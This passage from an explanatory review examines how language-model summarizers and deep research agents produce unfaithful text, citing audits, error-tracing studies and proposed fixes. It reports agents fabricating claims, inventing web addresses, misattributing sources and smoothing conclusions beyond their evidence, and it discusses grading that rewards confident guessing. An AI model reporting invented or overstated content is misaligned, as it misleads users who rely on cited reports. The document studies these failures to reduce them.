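Synthesis could produce more errors than the formula gives. Each lookup may be harder when there are more similar trials to confuse. If the error rate per detail rose from 2% to 4%, a statement with four details would be wrong 15.1% of the time, assuming errors are independent. An early mistake can also lead to later ones if the model builds on it.

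Roig's comparison of questions that need one document with questions that need several allows a rough check of the formula. Llama 3.1 405B got 95.1% of the single-document questions right and 85.7% of the cross-document ones, about what the formula predicts if a cross-document question takes three independent steps. The same calculation gives 1.6 steps for GLM 4.5 and 4.4 for Qwen3 14B. Every model got the same kinds of questions, so the number of steps can't explain these differences. Weaker models seem to have more trouble combining documents than their single-document accuracy predicts.

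### What training rewards

Training can also teach a model to write things its sources don't support. XSum's reference summaries did this by including names that weren't in the articles. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Nan and colleagues removed such examples from the training data, but it covered only summaries of single articles.

Grading may have a similar effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models encourage guessing. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model with even a small chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, one gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty and the rest gave none. The same incentive applies to models that can search for sources,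 whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that rewarding long, confident answers over accurate ones would push models toward detailed fabrications. Both papers offer arguments rather than experiments. Neither compares models trained under different grading rules or looks specifically at synthesis.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score is

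*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 95%, a wrong answer loses 19 points. A statement that is right 98% of the time has an expected score of 0.60, so it is worth making. A statement that depends on four such details is right 92.2% of the time and has an expected score of about −0.55, so the model scores better by leaving it out. Under ordinary grading, both statements are worth making, so there is no incentive for a model to be more cautious when it combines sources than when it copies from one.

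## Errors in the reports that research agents compile

Unlike a summarizer, which usually gets a fixed set of sources and writes once, a research agent finds its own sources and rewrites its text several times before anyone reads it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labor common in open-source systems. A search engine retrieves web pages, and a searcher condenses them into summaries and word-for-word snippets. A researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report.

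Each agent works mainly from what the one before it wrote, so every handover can change the content or lose a citation. Suppose the searcher passes on two of the painkiller results, "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30% [A]" and "In 400 adults, pain fell by 10% [C]". The researcher might shorten them to "Pain in adults fell by 10% to 30% [A]", which no longer cites trial C. The orchestrator might then write "Pain in adults fell by up to 30%", with no citation. Both rewrites are faithful, but a reader can't check the final sentence. If the researcher had instead written "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30% [A][C]", the orchestrator could have copied it exactly, and the report would contain a false sentence that cites two real sources.

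An orchestrator can lose citations when it compiles researchers' notes. Hirsch and colleagues found a case in which a researcher's note quoted Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and linked to it. The orchestrator paraphrased the quotation accurately but left out the link.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Most audits look only at the finished report and compare its citations with the linked pages. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 models with web search, using queries from a pool of 130. A program extracted each cited sentence with its citation and tried to open the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts.

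| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
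| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

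Citations from the leading models almost always link to a working page on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 on factual support, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

The last column probably understates how faithful the reports were. The judge gave no credit when it was uncertain. The program also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the writer didn't mean it to cover. Each citation had to support by itself the whole sentence, so a correct synthesis of two sources could fail.

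### What happens when an agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make before writing. The table gives the share of citations that supported the facts in their sentences.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
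| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Factual support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Opus 4.6, but at every depth at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The models still found suitable pages but described them less accurately. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which a model with more passages to combine is more likely to mix up their facts.

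The experiment can't confirm that merging is the cause, because deeper search also lengthens the input and may lengthen the report. If an agent that searches more attaches more citations to each sentence, the scoring method alone would lower its result, because each citation has to support the sentence by itself. A report based on two tool calls can cite only a few pages, so the starting figures probably come from fewer citations. Still, Opus 4.6 did better at 150 calls than GPT-5.4 did at 10, so deeper search doesn't have to reduce accuracy as much as it did for GPT-5.4.

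### Other audits and what they count

Published accuracy rates for the same product vary widely, partly because audits count different things. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. It defined citation accuracy as the share of statement-source pairs in which the page gives enough evidence for the statement. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to write surveys of academic fields and measured the share of cited statements that matched their sources. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) sorted claim-source pairs into full, partial and no support, and reported the share with full support.

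| Research agent | Citation accuracy, Du and colleagues | Match rate, Li and colleagues | Full support, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 78.9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 72.9% | 55% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | not tested | 56% |
| Qwen | not tested | not tested | 69% |

Perplexity's agent is the most accurate in one column and close to the least accurate in another. Much of the disagreement seems to come from partial support. Fan and colleagues also report an average score, in which full support counts as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. Subtracting this average from the share with full support gives the share with no support:

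no support = full support − average score

For OpenAI, the share of claims with no support is 0.71 − 0.49, or 22%, so 78% had at least partial support, compared with 86% for Perplexity and 91% for Gemini. OpenAI's agent is therefore best if only full support counts, but worst if partial support is enough. Perplexity and Gemini more often cited pages that supported part of a claim. A checker gets this result when it compares one source with a sentence based on several.

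Li and colleagues found that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. In reports by OpenAI's agent, which ran on o3, 78.9% of cited statements matched their sources, but when the researchers gave o3 ordinary search tools, only 31.4% did. They also had two other models look up statements without citations online and vote on whether they were true. The models judged 95.8% of these statements in the agent's reports to be true. This rate measures factuality rather than faithfulness, so it isn't comparable with the 78.9%.

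One of the mismatches was a binding error. OpenAI's agent cited a paper on a method for training models to write database queries and summarized it correctly, but credited the work to Kulkarni, who was not one of its authors. Kulkarni had written a different paper on the same subject, which the report did not cite.

High scores for overall quality don't imply accurate citations. DeepResearch Bench scores a report's quality against a reference report, with 50 meaning equally good, and the evaluators clean up the citations before the judge reads the text. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 53.4 for Claude's research agent and 50.2 for Gemini's, but these don't measure whether the sources support the reports. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score evidence separately from readability in *CompareDR*, which covers 360 reports by nine current systems. But they verify only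 claims that could affect the judgment, so their evidence score isn't an error rate either. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks the full chain from a claim to its citation, the passage behind it and the reliability of the source.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Checking citations one by one can't show whether a report gives a balanced account of its sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured this in seven systems. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. For example, "The drug relieves pain", with a citation to trial A, would be a smoothed claim if the report also cited trial B, which found no relief.

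Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches all the cited documents twice for each one, first for supporting evidence and then for evidence that limits or contradicts it. It groups the findings by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. In one report, an agent concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than a design built around Stable Diffusion, an established image generator. In one of the cited papers, people preferred the token-based model's images, but a table in the same paper showed that the model scored lower than a version of Stable Diffusion on an automatic test.

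Singha Roy and colleagues consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. Depending on the dataset, about 25% to 27% of conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These are shares of the main conclusions, not of all sentences. The scores may also be somewhat harsh, because a program that looks for limitations will find some in almost any short statement about research.

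Gemini also cited the most documents, and systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more. Within a single system, however, the number of documents a report cited was almost unrelated to its score (a correlation of 0.03). The differences between systems may therefore come from how they write rather than how many sources they combine. This is a reason for caution about the search-depth experiment, although it measured support for individual facts rather than overall balance.

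### References that do not exist

An agent can also cite a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited on the DeepResearch Bench tasks. If an address didn't open, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted it as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

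Each system hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of the web addresses it cited. The pooled rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents and 4.8% for eight models with simple web search, but the difference mostly reflects one product. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent, which cited 113 addresses per question, had a rate of 13.3% and produced about nine in ten of the agents' invented addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler systems, so the pooled rates are weak evidence that longer research leads to more invented addresses. The archive is also incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

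Invented web addresses are easier to fix than unsupported claims, because a program can detect many of them without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim.

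In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Rao and colleagues cite, a New York lawyer was punished for submitting a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer used a chatbot, not a research agent, but a research report with false references exposes its user to the same risk.

### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

Hirsch and colleagues used the logs of three open-source systems to find out where errors in their reports began, which an audit of the finished reports can't show. TrajectoryKit, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent held the top three places on the open-source leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. Each system wrote reports on 20 of the benchmark's English tasks.

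The basic test compares one sentence by one agent with everything that agent received. GPT-5 mini acts as the judge:

1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If these passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is "uncited input reliance".
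3. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is "uncited output".
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is "insufficient citations". Otherwise, the sentence is correct.

Suppose an orchestrator receives the note "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30% [A]. In 400 adults, pain fell by 10% [C]. The drug is cheap."

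| Error | Example of an orchestrator's sentence |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | In 400 adults, pain fell by 30% [A][C]. |
| Uncited input reliance | The drug costs little [A]. |
| Uncited output | Pain fell by 10% in 400 adults. |
| Insufficient citations | Pain fell by 30% in 200 adults and by 10% in 400 [A]. |

Only the hallucination is unfaithful to the note. The other sentences repeat what the note says but don't give the reader the right sources. The judge can combine passages from different documents, so a correct synthesis can pass, which it can't in checks that read one document at a time. But the judge could miss a binding error, because it is instructed to count a sentence as fully supported if most of its information has support.

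The test for word-for-word snippets is simpler. They pass if the full page supports them, and they can fail if they leave out context that changes their meaning.

To trace an error, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but isn't supported by the pages it cites. They test whether the agent that wrote the sentence made a mistake. If it did, they attribute the error to that agent and stop. If not, they repeat the test on the agent that wrote the supporting passages, and continue until they find a mistake or reach an original web page.

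### Rewriting one page and merging several

Hirsch and colleagues also tested samples of each agent's output, whether or not it reached the final report. They took up to ten sentences or snippets per agent from each task. The table lists the language model used for each role, since the systems don't use the same model throughout.

| System | Text tested | Model | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
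| AI-Q | Snippets copied from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher's notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator's report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Snippets copied from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher's notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
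| MS-Agent | Reporter's draft | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator's edits | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher's notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator's report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had one failure in 110 (0.9%), while its snippets had seven in 110 (6.4%), so rewording one document can be as reliable as copying from it. The difference is only six failures, and some of the summaries may be copies, because MS-Agent passes on very short pages unchanged. But even with a few more failures, the summaries' failure rate would be far below the 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries of several pages.

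That contrast is between two systems that use different models, which could explain part of it. Hirsch and colleagues think the type of error depends mainly on how capable the model is, because the stronger models in AI-Q and MS-Agent mostly made citation errors while the weaker ones mostly hallucinated. Missing citations are unlikely to explain the contrast, because the summaries in both systems automatically inherit the sources behind them.

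TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b for every role, so the differences between roles are hard to explain by capability. The model made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarized one page, 50.0% when it wrote notes from several and 92.5% when it assembled the report, and most of these mistakes were hallucinations. The results from MS-Agent are also hard to explain by capability. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in that system, made almost no mistakes when it summarized single pages. The larger GPT-5 mini made mistakes in 46.6% of the sentences it wrote as the researcher, and 92% of these mistakes were hallucinations, so about 43% of the sentences were unfaithful to their input.

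These comparisons are among the best evidence that merging documents causes errors in working research agents. They are not controlled experiments, though, because agents that merge documents also tend to have longer inputs and different instructions.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it gave the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. Random mistakes at that rate couldn't turn 0.9% into 62.0%, but a judge that rejected correct syntheses more often than correct paraphrases would exaggerate the gap between the two.

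### Why most final errors start with the orchestrator

In AI-Q's reports, 84.7% of the errors traced back to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of errors rather than of sentences. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7%, meaning that cited sources supported 58.7% of the statements that needed a citation. The other 41.3% had errors, and 84.7% of that is about 35% of the statements, close to the orchestrator's mistake rate.

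More surprisingly, the researcher accounts for only 14.8% of the final errors, although it made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences. One reason is that tracing starts from the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a number and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts.

This rule can't be the whole explanation. The orchestrator handled about 69% of sentences correctly, and if 70.8% of those had inherited a researcher's mistake, the researcher would have caused errors in almost half of the report's sentences. The actual figure was about 6%, so most of the researcher's mistakes must not have reached the report as errors. The orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes, and AI-Q attaches the original snippets to each note, so the orchestrator can work from those instead. The final check also uses the full web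 page, which may support a statement that the researcher's shorter input did not.

About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors in sentences that were faithful to the notes, so most were less serious than the overall error rate suggests. AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7%, but most of the remaining 41.3% of statements weren't made up. Hallucinations accounted for 31% of all the final errors, or about 13% of the statements that needed a citation. Two simple repairs at the orchestrator stage each raised citation recall by about 5 points.

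The other systems failed in different ways. MS-Agent's citation recall was 28.5%, partly because its reports sometimes cited its notes by internal numbers that mean nothing to a reader. About 11% of its final errors were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was 7.1%, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent on overall report quality.

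### Errors across a whole research run

Some errors start early and pass through every later check. In one AI-Q run, the search service's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with other agencies and partners. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim. The researcher repeated it in a note and added links to real articles, and the orchestrator summarized the note accurately and kept the links. Both agents were faithful to their input, but the reader still received an invented claim with citations to articles that didn't support it.

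Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for such errors in all the steps that six research agents showed to users. They distinguish four kinds:

- Grounding errors are claims that the agent made up or attributed to the wrong source.
- Noise-induced errors occur when the agent finds relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- Intent errors occur when its plan ignores or misreads part of the request.
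- Propagation errors are later steps based on an earlier hallucination.

The table divides the grounding errors into fabrications, where no source the agent retrieved supports the claim, and misattributions, where the cited source doesn't support the claim but another retrieved source does.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |
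| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

For every agent except OpenAI's and Grok's, roughly half or more of these errors were misattributions, which can't be distinguished from inventions by checking only the cited page. The error rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 tasks for having made two other agents hallucinate most, and altered the other 25 so that they had no correct answer. Gemini's agent answered all 25 of these impossible questions. Salesforce's agent recognized 80% of them as impossible but failed to answer any of the solvable short-answer questions.

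Fewer than 2% of the steps that the agents planned were based on an earlier hallucination. When Zhan and colleagues also linked claims to the earlier false claims they followed from, they found that in Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came from the first third. They compare this to falling dominoes, but an early error has more chances to lead to another because more steps follow it, and a claim that resembles an earlier one doesn't necessarily come from it.

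Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, used GPT-5 to classify errors in 100 runs by each of two open research systems. A run could have several kinds of error.

| Runs with this error | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Ignoring contradictions or relying too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
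| Drifting away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The term "synthesis hallucination" is misleading as a description of how models combine sources. It covers content with little support in the retrieved sources, which often appears when an agent hasn't found enough material to fill a section of its report. Many of these cases are therefore inventions rather than confusions between sources. Ignoring contradictions is closer to a failure of synthesis, and it was less common in both systems. Because the systems run on different models, comparing them can't show whether the model or the software around it caused the differences in their results.

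Zhan and colleagues found that the agents they studied drew heavily on pages retrieved early and much less on later ones, even when the later pages were more relevant. The agents also preferred information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. This pattern held for all six agents. By this pattern, an agent that found ten papers about the painkiller in adults and one about children would be more likely to leave out the paper about children.

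## What changes when writing is tied more closely to extracts

When a model combines sources, it rewords them, merges them, draws on its training and sometimes loses citations, all in the same sentence. A fix that removes only one of these causes of unfaithfulness can help separate it from the others.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q, the research agent for which most of the final errors began with the orchestrator. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets copied from the pages the notes cited. The other kept the notes but added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. Each version wrote reports on 50 tasks. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The figures after ± are standard errors.

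| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both repairs raised recall by about 5 points and left report quality unchanged. Gains this small could be due to chance. If the scores were independent, each gain would have a standard error between 5 and 6 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because every version worked on the same tasks, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report it.

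The snippets' apparent success may not be due to extraction alone. The researcher's notes merge several pages, so dropping them removed a round of merging as well as a round of rewording. Dropping them also moved the merging from Nemotron Nano 30B, a small model, to GPT-5.2, which may be better at it.

The orchestrator itself may not have become any more accurate. In the earlier traces, the researcher caused 14.8% of the final errors. Recall was 64.5%, so errors affected 35.5% of statements, and 14.8% of that is 5.3 points, almost exactly the gain from the snippets. Removing the researcher's errors could therefore explain the gain. The match could also be a coincidence, since the traces covered only 20 tasks and Hirsch and colleagues didn't trace errors again after the swap.

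The added instruction further weakens the case for extraction because it raised recall just as much while the orchestrator was still reading merged notes. Hirsch and colleagues did trace errors after this change. The orchestrator's share of the final errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and citation errors fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors. Combined with the recall figures, these shares imply that its citation errors fell from about 21% to 14% of statements, while its hallucinations stayed at about 9%. This estimate is rough because the original traces covered fewer tasks, but it suggests that the instruction mostly corrected citations rather than reducing unfaithful content.

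### Choosing the passages before writing

A more thorough repair makes the model commit to its evidence before it writes. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out relevant passages from the documents, and a program discards any that it can't find in the source.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
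3. The model writes one sentence from each group. If *C*ᵢ is the group for sentence *s*ᵢ, it looks for the sentence with the highest probability *p*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *C*ᵢ).

For the painkiller, the model might select the results of trials A and C, group them and write "Pain fell in both adult trials". The group then serves as the sentence's citation. The formula includes the earlier sentences because they help the text hold together. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30% were more cohesive when the model was given the sentences it had already written.

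Slobodkin and colleagues compared this method with one that cites whole documents, using Gemini for both. In the version that people evaluated, the model planned and wrote the text in a single call.

| Task | What the citation covers | Sentences fully supported | Time to check | Cited text per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several articles | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 844 tokens |
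| Summaries of several articles | Passages chosen first | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 75 tokens |
| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 2,153 tokens |
| Answers to questions | Passages chosen first | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 48 tokens |

Choosing passages first improved support for answers but lowered it for summaries. 75 tokens of chosen text are much less likely than a whole article to contain every detail of a sentence, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the summaries were less faithful. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. The model could still see the text around its chosen passages and sometimes used it without citing it.

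The study shows that readers can check such sentences in about half the time. It doesn't show whether the sentences agree better with the full documents, because the evaluators judged each method only against the text it cited.

### Merging claims as a separate step

Attribute First has no way to record that two passages state the same fact. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system called CAMS that adds this step. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to extract claims and write the summary:

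1. The model breaks each document into short claims that make sense on their own, and copies out a quotation for each. A program finds the quotation in the document or drops the claim.
2. Smaller models group claims from different documents if each entails the other, and link claims that contradict each other.
3. A selector picks groups that are important, well supported and not repetitive.
4. The model writes the summary and ends every sentence with the labels of the groups it used.
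5. A checker tests whether the cited passages entail the whole sentence and each separate fact in it. The system tries to repair a failed sentence up to twice, then deletes it.

The entailment test in step 2 matters because statements with similar wording can disagree. A program that measures similarity would group "30 killed" with "47 killed", and the results of trial A with those of trial C. Adding the test raised the precision of the grouping from 71% to 90%.

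Every sentence in the summary links to real passages, but Guan points out that the passages may not support it. For example, "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" could link to real passages from trials A and C without being supported by them, and only the checker could stop it.

Guan tested CAMS on sets of news articles. AlignScore measures agreement with the source. Three human annotators judged 255 claims from each complete system.

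| System | AlignScore | Citation precision | Claims that people judged fully supported | Time to check a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary citing passages | 0.79 | 59% | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Attribute First | 0.85 | 76% | 82% | 14 seconds |
| CAMS without the final check | 0.86 | 77% | – | – |
| CAMS | 0.91 | 84% | 89% | 9 seconds |

The automatic scores may favor CAMS because its checker is related to the models used in the metrics. All the faithfulness metrics rely on entailment, and the model that measured citation precision was trained on some of the same data as the checker. Guan acknowledges this and treats the human ratings as the only fully independent evidence. The systems rank in the same order on the human ratings as on the automatic scores.

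Most of CAMS's advantage over Attribute First disappears without the final check. CAMS leads by only 0.06 in AlignScore, and Guan attributes 0.05 of CAMS's score to the check, though he argues that the check doesn't explain CAMS's lead. The lead in citation precision also falls from 8 points to 1 without the check.

Checking alone isn't enough either. When Guan ran the same checker on Attribute First's summaries, precision rose by only 1 point and citation recall fell from 78% to 63%, because the checker deleted many sentences. On CAMS's unchecked summaries, it raised precision by 7 points and lowered recall by 1 point. Guan says this is because CAMS can usually repair a bad citation instead of deleting the sentence.

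Another test kept the claims and groups but had a program add the citations after the summary was written. Precision fell from 84% to 79%, and 11% of sentences had no citation. Guan concludes that choosing the evidence first mainly ensures that sentences have citations and does little to improve accuracy.

Grouping had a clearer effect. Guan gave the systems facts that at least two articles supported and measured what share of the supporting sources each one found. CAMS found 64%, but only 31% without grouping. Attribute First found 38%. On a different set of stories, CAMS presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for an ordinary summary. These gains come from handling the merging explicitly rather than from copying, since CAMS writes its sentences in its own words.

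The extraction step also introduces errors. To make a claim stand alone, the model has to replace words like "they" with a name, time or place, and in a sample of 300 claims it got this wrong about 12% of the time. If a system turned "They also slept better" into a claim about the wrong trial, it would pass the mistake on with an accurate quotation attached.

### Encouraging a model to copy

Other repairs act directly on the wording. *BLooP* does this while the model chooses each token. If the previous token and a candidate *v* appear side by side in a source sentence, the candidate's score *L*(*v*) gets a fixed bonus:

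*L*′(*v*) = *L*(*v*) + α

For Llama 3.1 8B, α is 3, so the bonus multiplies the candidate's odds relative to a token without it by *e*³, or about 20. The method needs no training, and it changed the top choice at roughly 7% to 15% of steps in the three models tested.

The evidence that BLooP makes summaries more faithful is weak. People compared 50 pairs of summaries by Llama and judged the BLooP version more faithful in nine, less faithful in four and equally faithful in the rest. A split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur by chance about 27% of the time. They judged readability to be the same in every pair.

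The loss of original wording is clearer. Of the words that appeared in human-written summaries but not in the article, Llama's summaries contained 4.0% without BLooP and 2.0% with it. For two-word phrases, the share fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

BLooP also can't prevent the false fusion in the painkiller example, because after "fell by" it gives "30%" and "10%" the same bonus.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of copying sentences from the effect of joining them. The researchers gave models passages and questions and compared several prompts. One prompt told the model to answer only with copied sentences in a sensible order. Another also let it write short phrases to connect them. The table gives the average of two automatic faithfulness scores over three datasets.

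| Model | Ordinary answer with citations | Copied sentences only | Copied sentences with connecting phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.4 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.6 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.6 | 91.0 | 80.5 |

Connecting phrases lowered scores by 5 to 11 points for three of the four models, although the prompt did not ask for new facts. A phrase such as "as a result" is itself a claim, and the sentences it joins may not support it.

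Automatic checkers approve copied text more easily, so the added words could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. A language model also compared the answers for twisted facts and causal errors. For Llama and DeepSeek-V3, it ranked the copied sentences with connecting phrases below even the ordinary answers.

Long and colleagues then trained models to prefer answers that copied heavily. After training on 365 examples, a Llama 3 8B model answered 92.8% of questions correctly on FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict common knowledge. The best alternative scored 80.2%. The comparison somewhat favors their model, because 241 of the training examples came from FaithEval, though none were test questions.

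Long and colleagues found that training a model to copy only slightly changed its internal representation of the passages. The model instead seemed to rely less on information it had learned earlier. The training may therefore work mainly by reducing competition between that information and the passages, which would help prevent inventions but not binding errors.

Training can also make a model more faithful without any instruction to copy. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words in summaries by four small models, then trained the models to make those words less likely. In the most stable version, each marked word with probability *p* adds −ε log(1 − *p*) to the penalty that training reduces, where ε sets how much the bad examples count. On dialogues, Llama 3.1 8B's AlignScore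 rose from 0.900 to 0.918.

In one dialogue, Pam needs someone to pick up balloons, and Robert asks her to text him the store's address. A model trained only on good summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. After training on the marked errors, the model correctly wrote that he had asked for it. This is a binding error within a single source, and correcting it didn't require copying. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much their models copied overall, so some of the improvement could come from rewording less, as Ladhak and colleagues found for earlier methods.

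### What quotations cannot express

Systems that answer only in quotations avoid rewording, but they can only repeat what a source already says, and they miss much of the relevant text. The extractor that Recski and colleagues trained found only 45% of the words that researchers had marked as relevant.

A model has more freedom when it writes its own sentences and attaches quotations to them, and better instructions can make those quotations support the sentences more fully. Zhang and colleagues first asked for a short quotation after each clinical claim. When they instead asked for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11.3 points on average, and the quotations became about 27% longer. For Claude Opus 5, the share of all claims with a complete supporting quotation rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Part of that increase may be ordinary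 variation, because two repeat runs with the original prompt gave about 43%.

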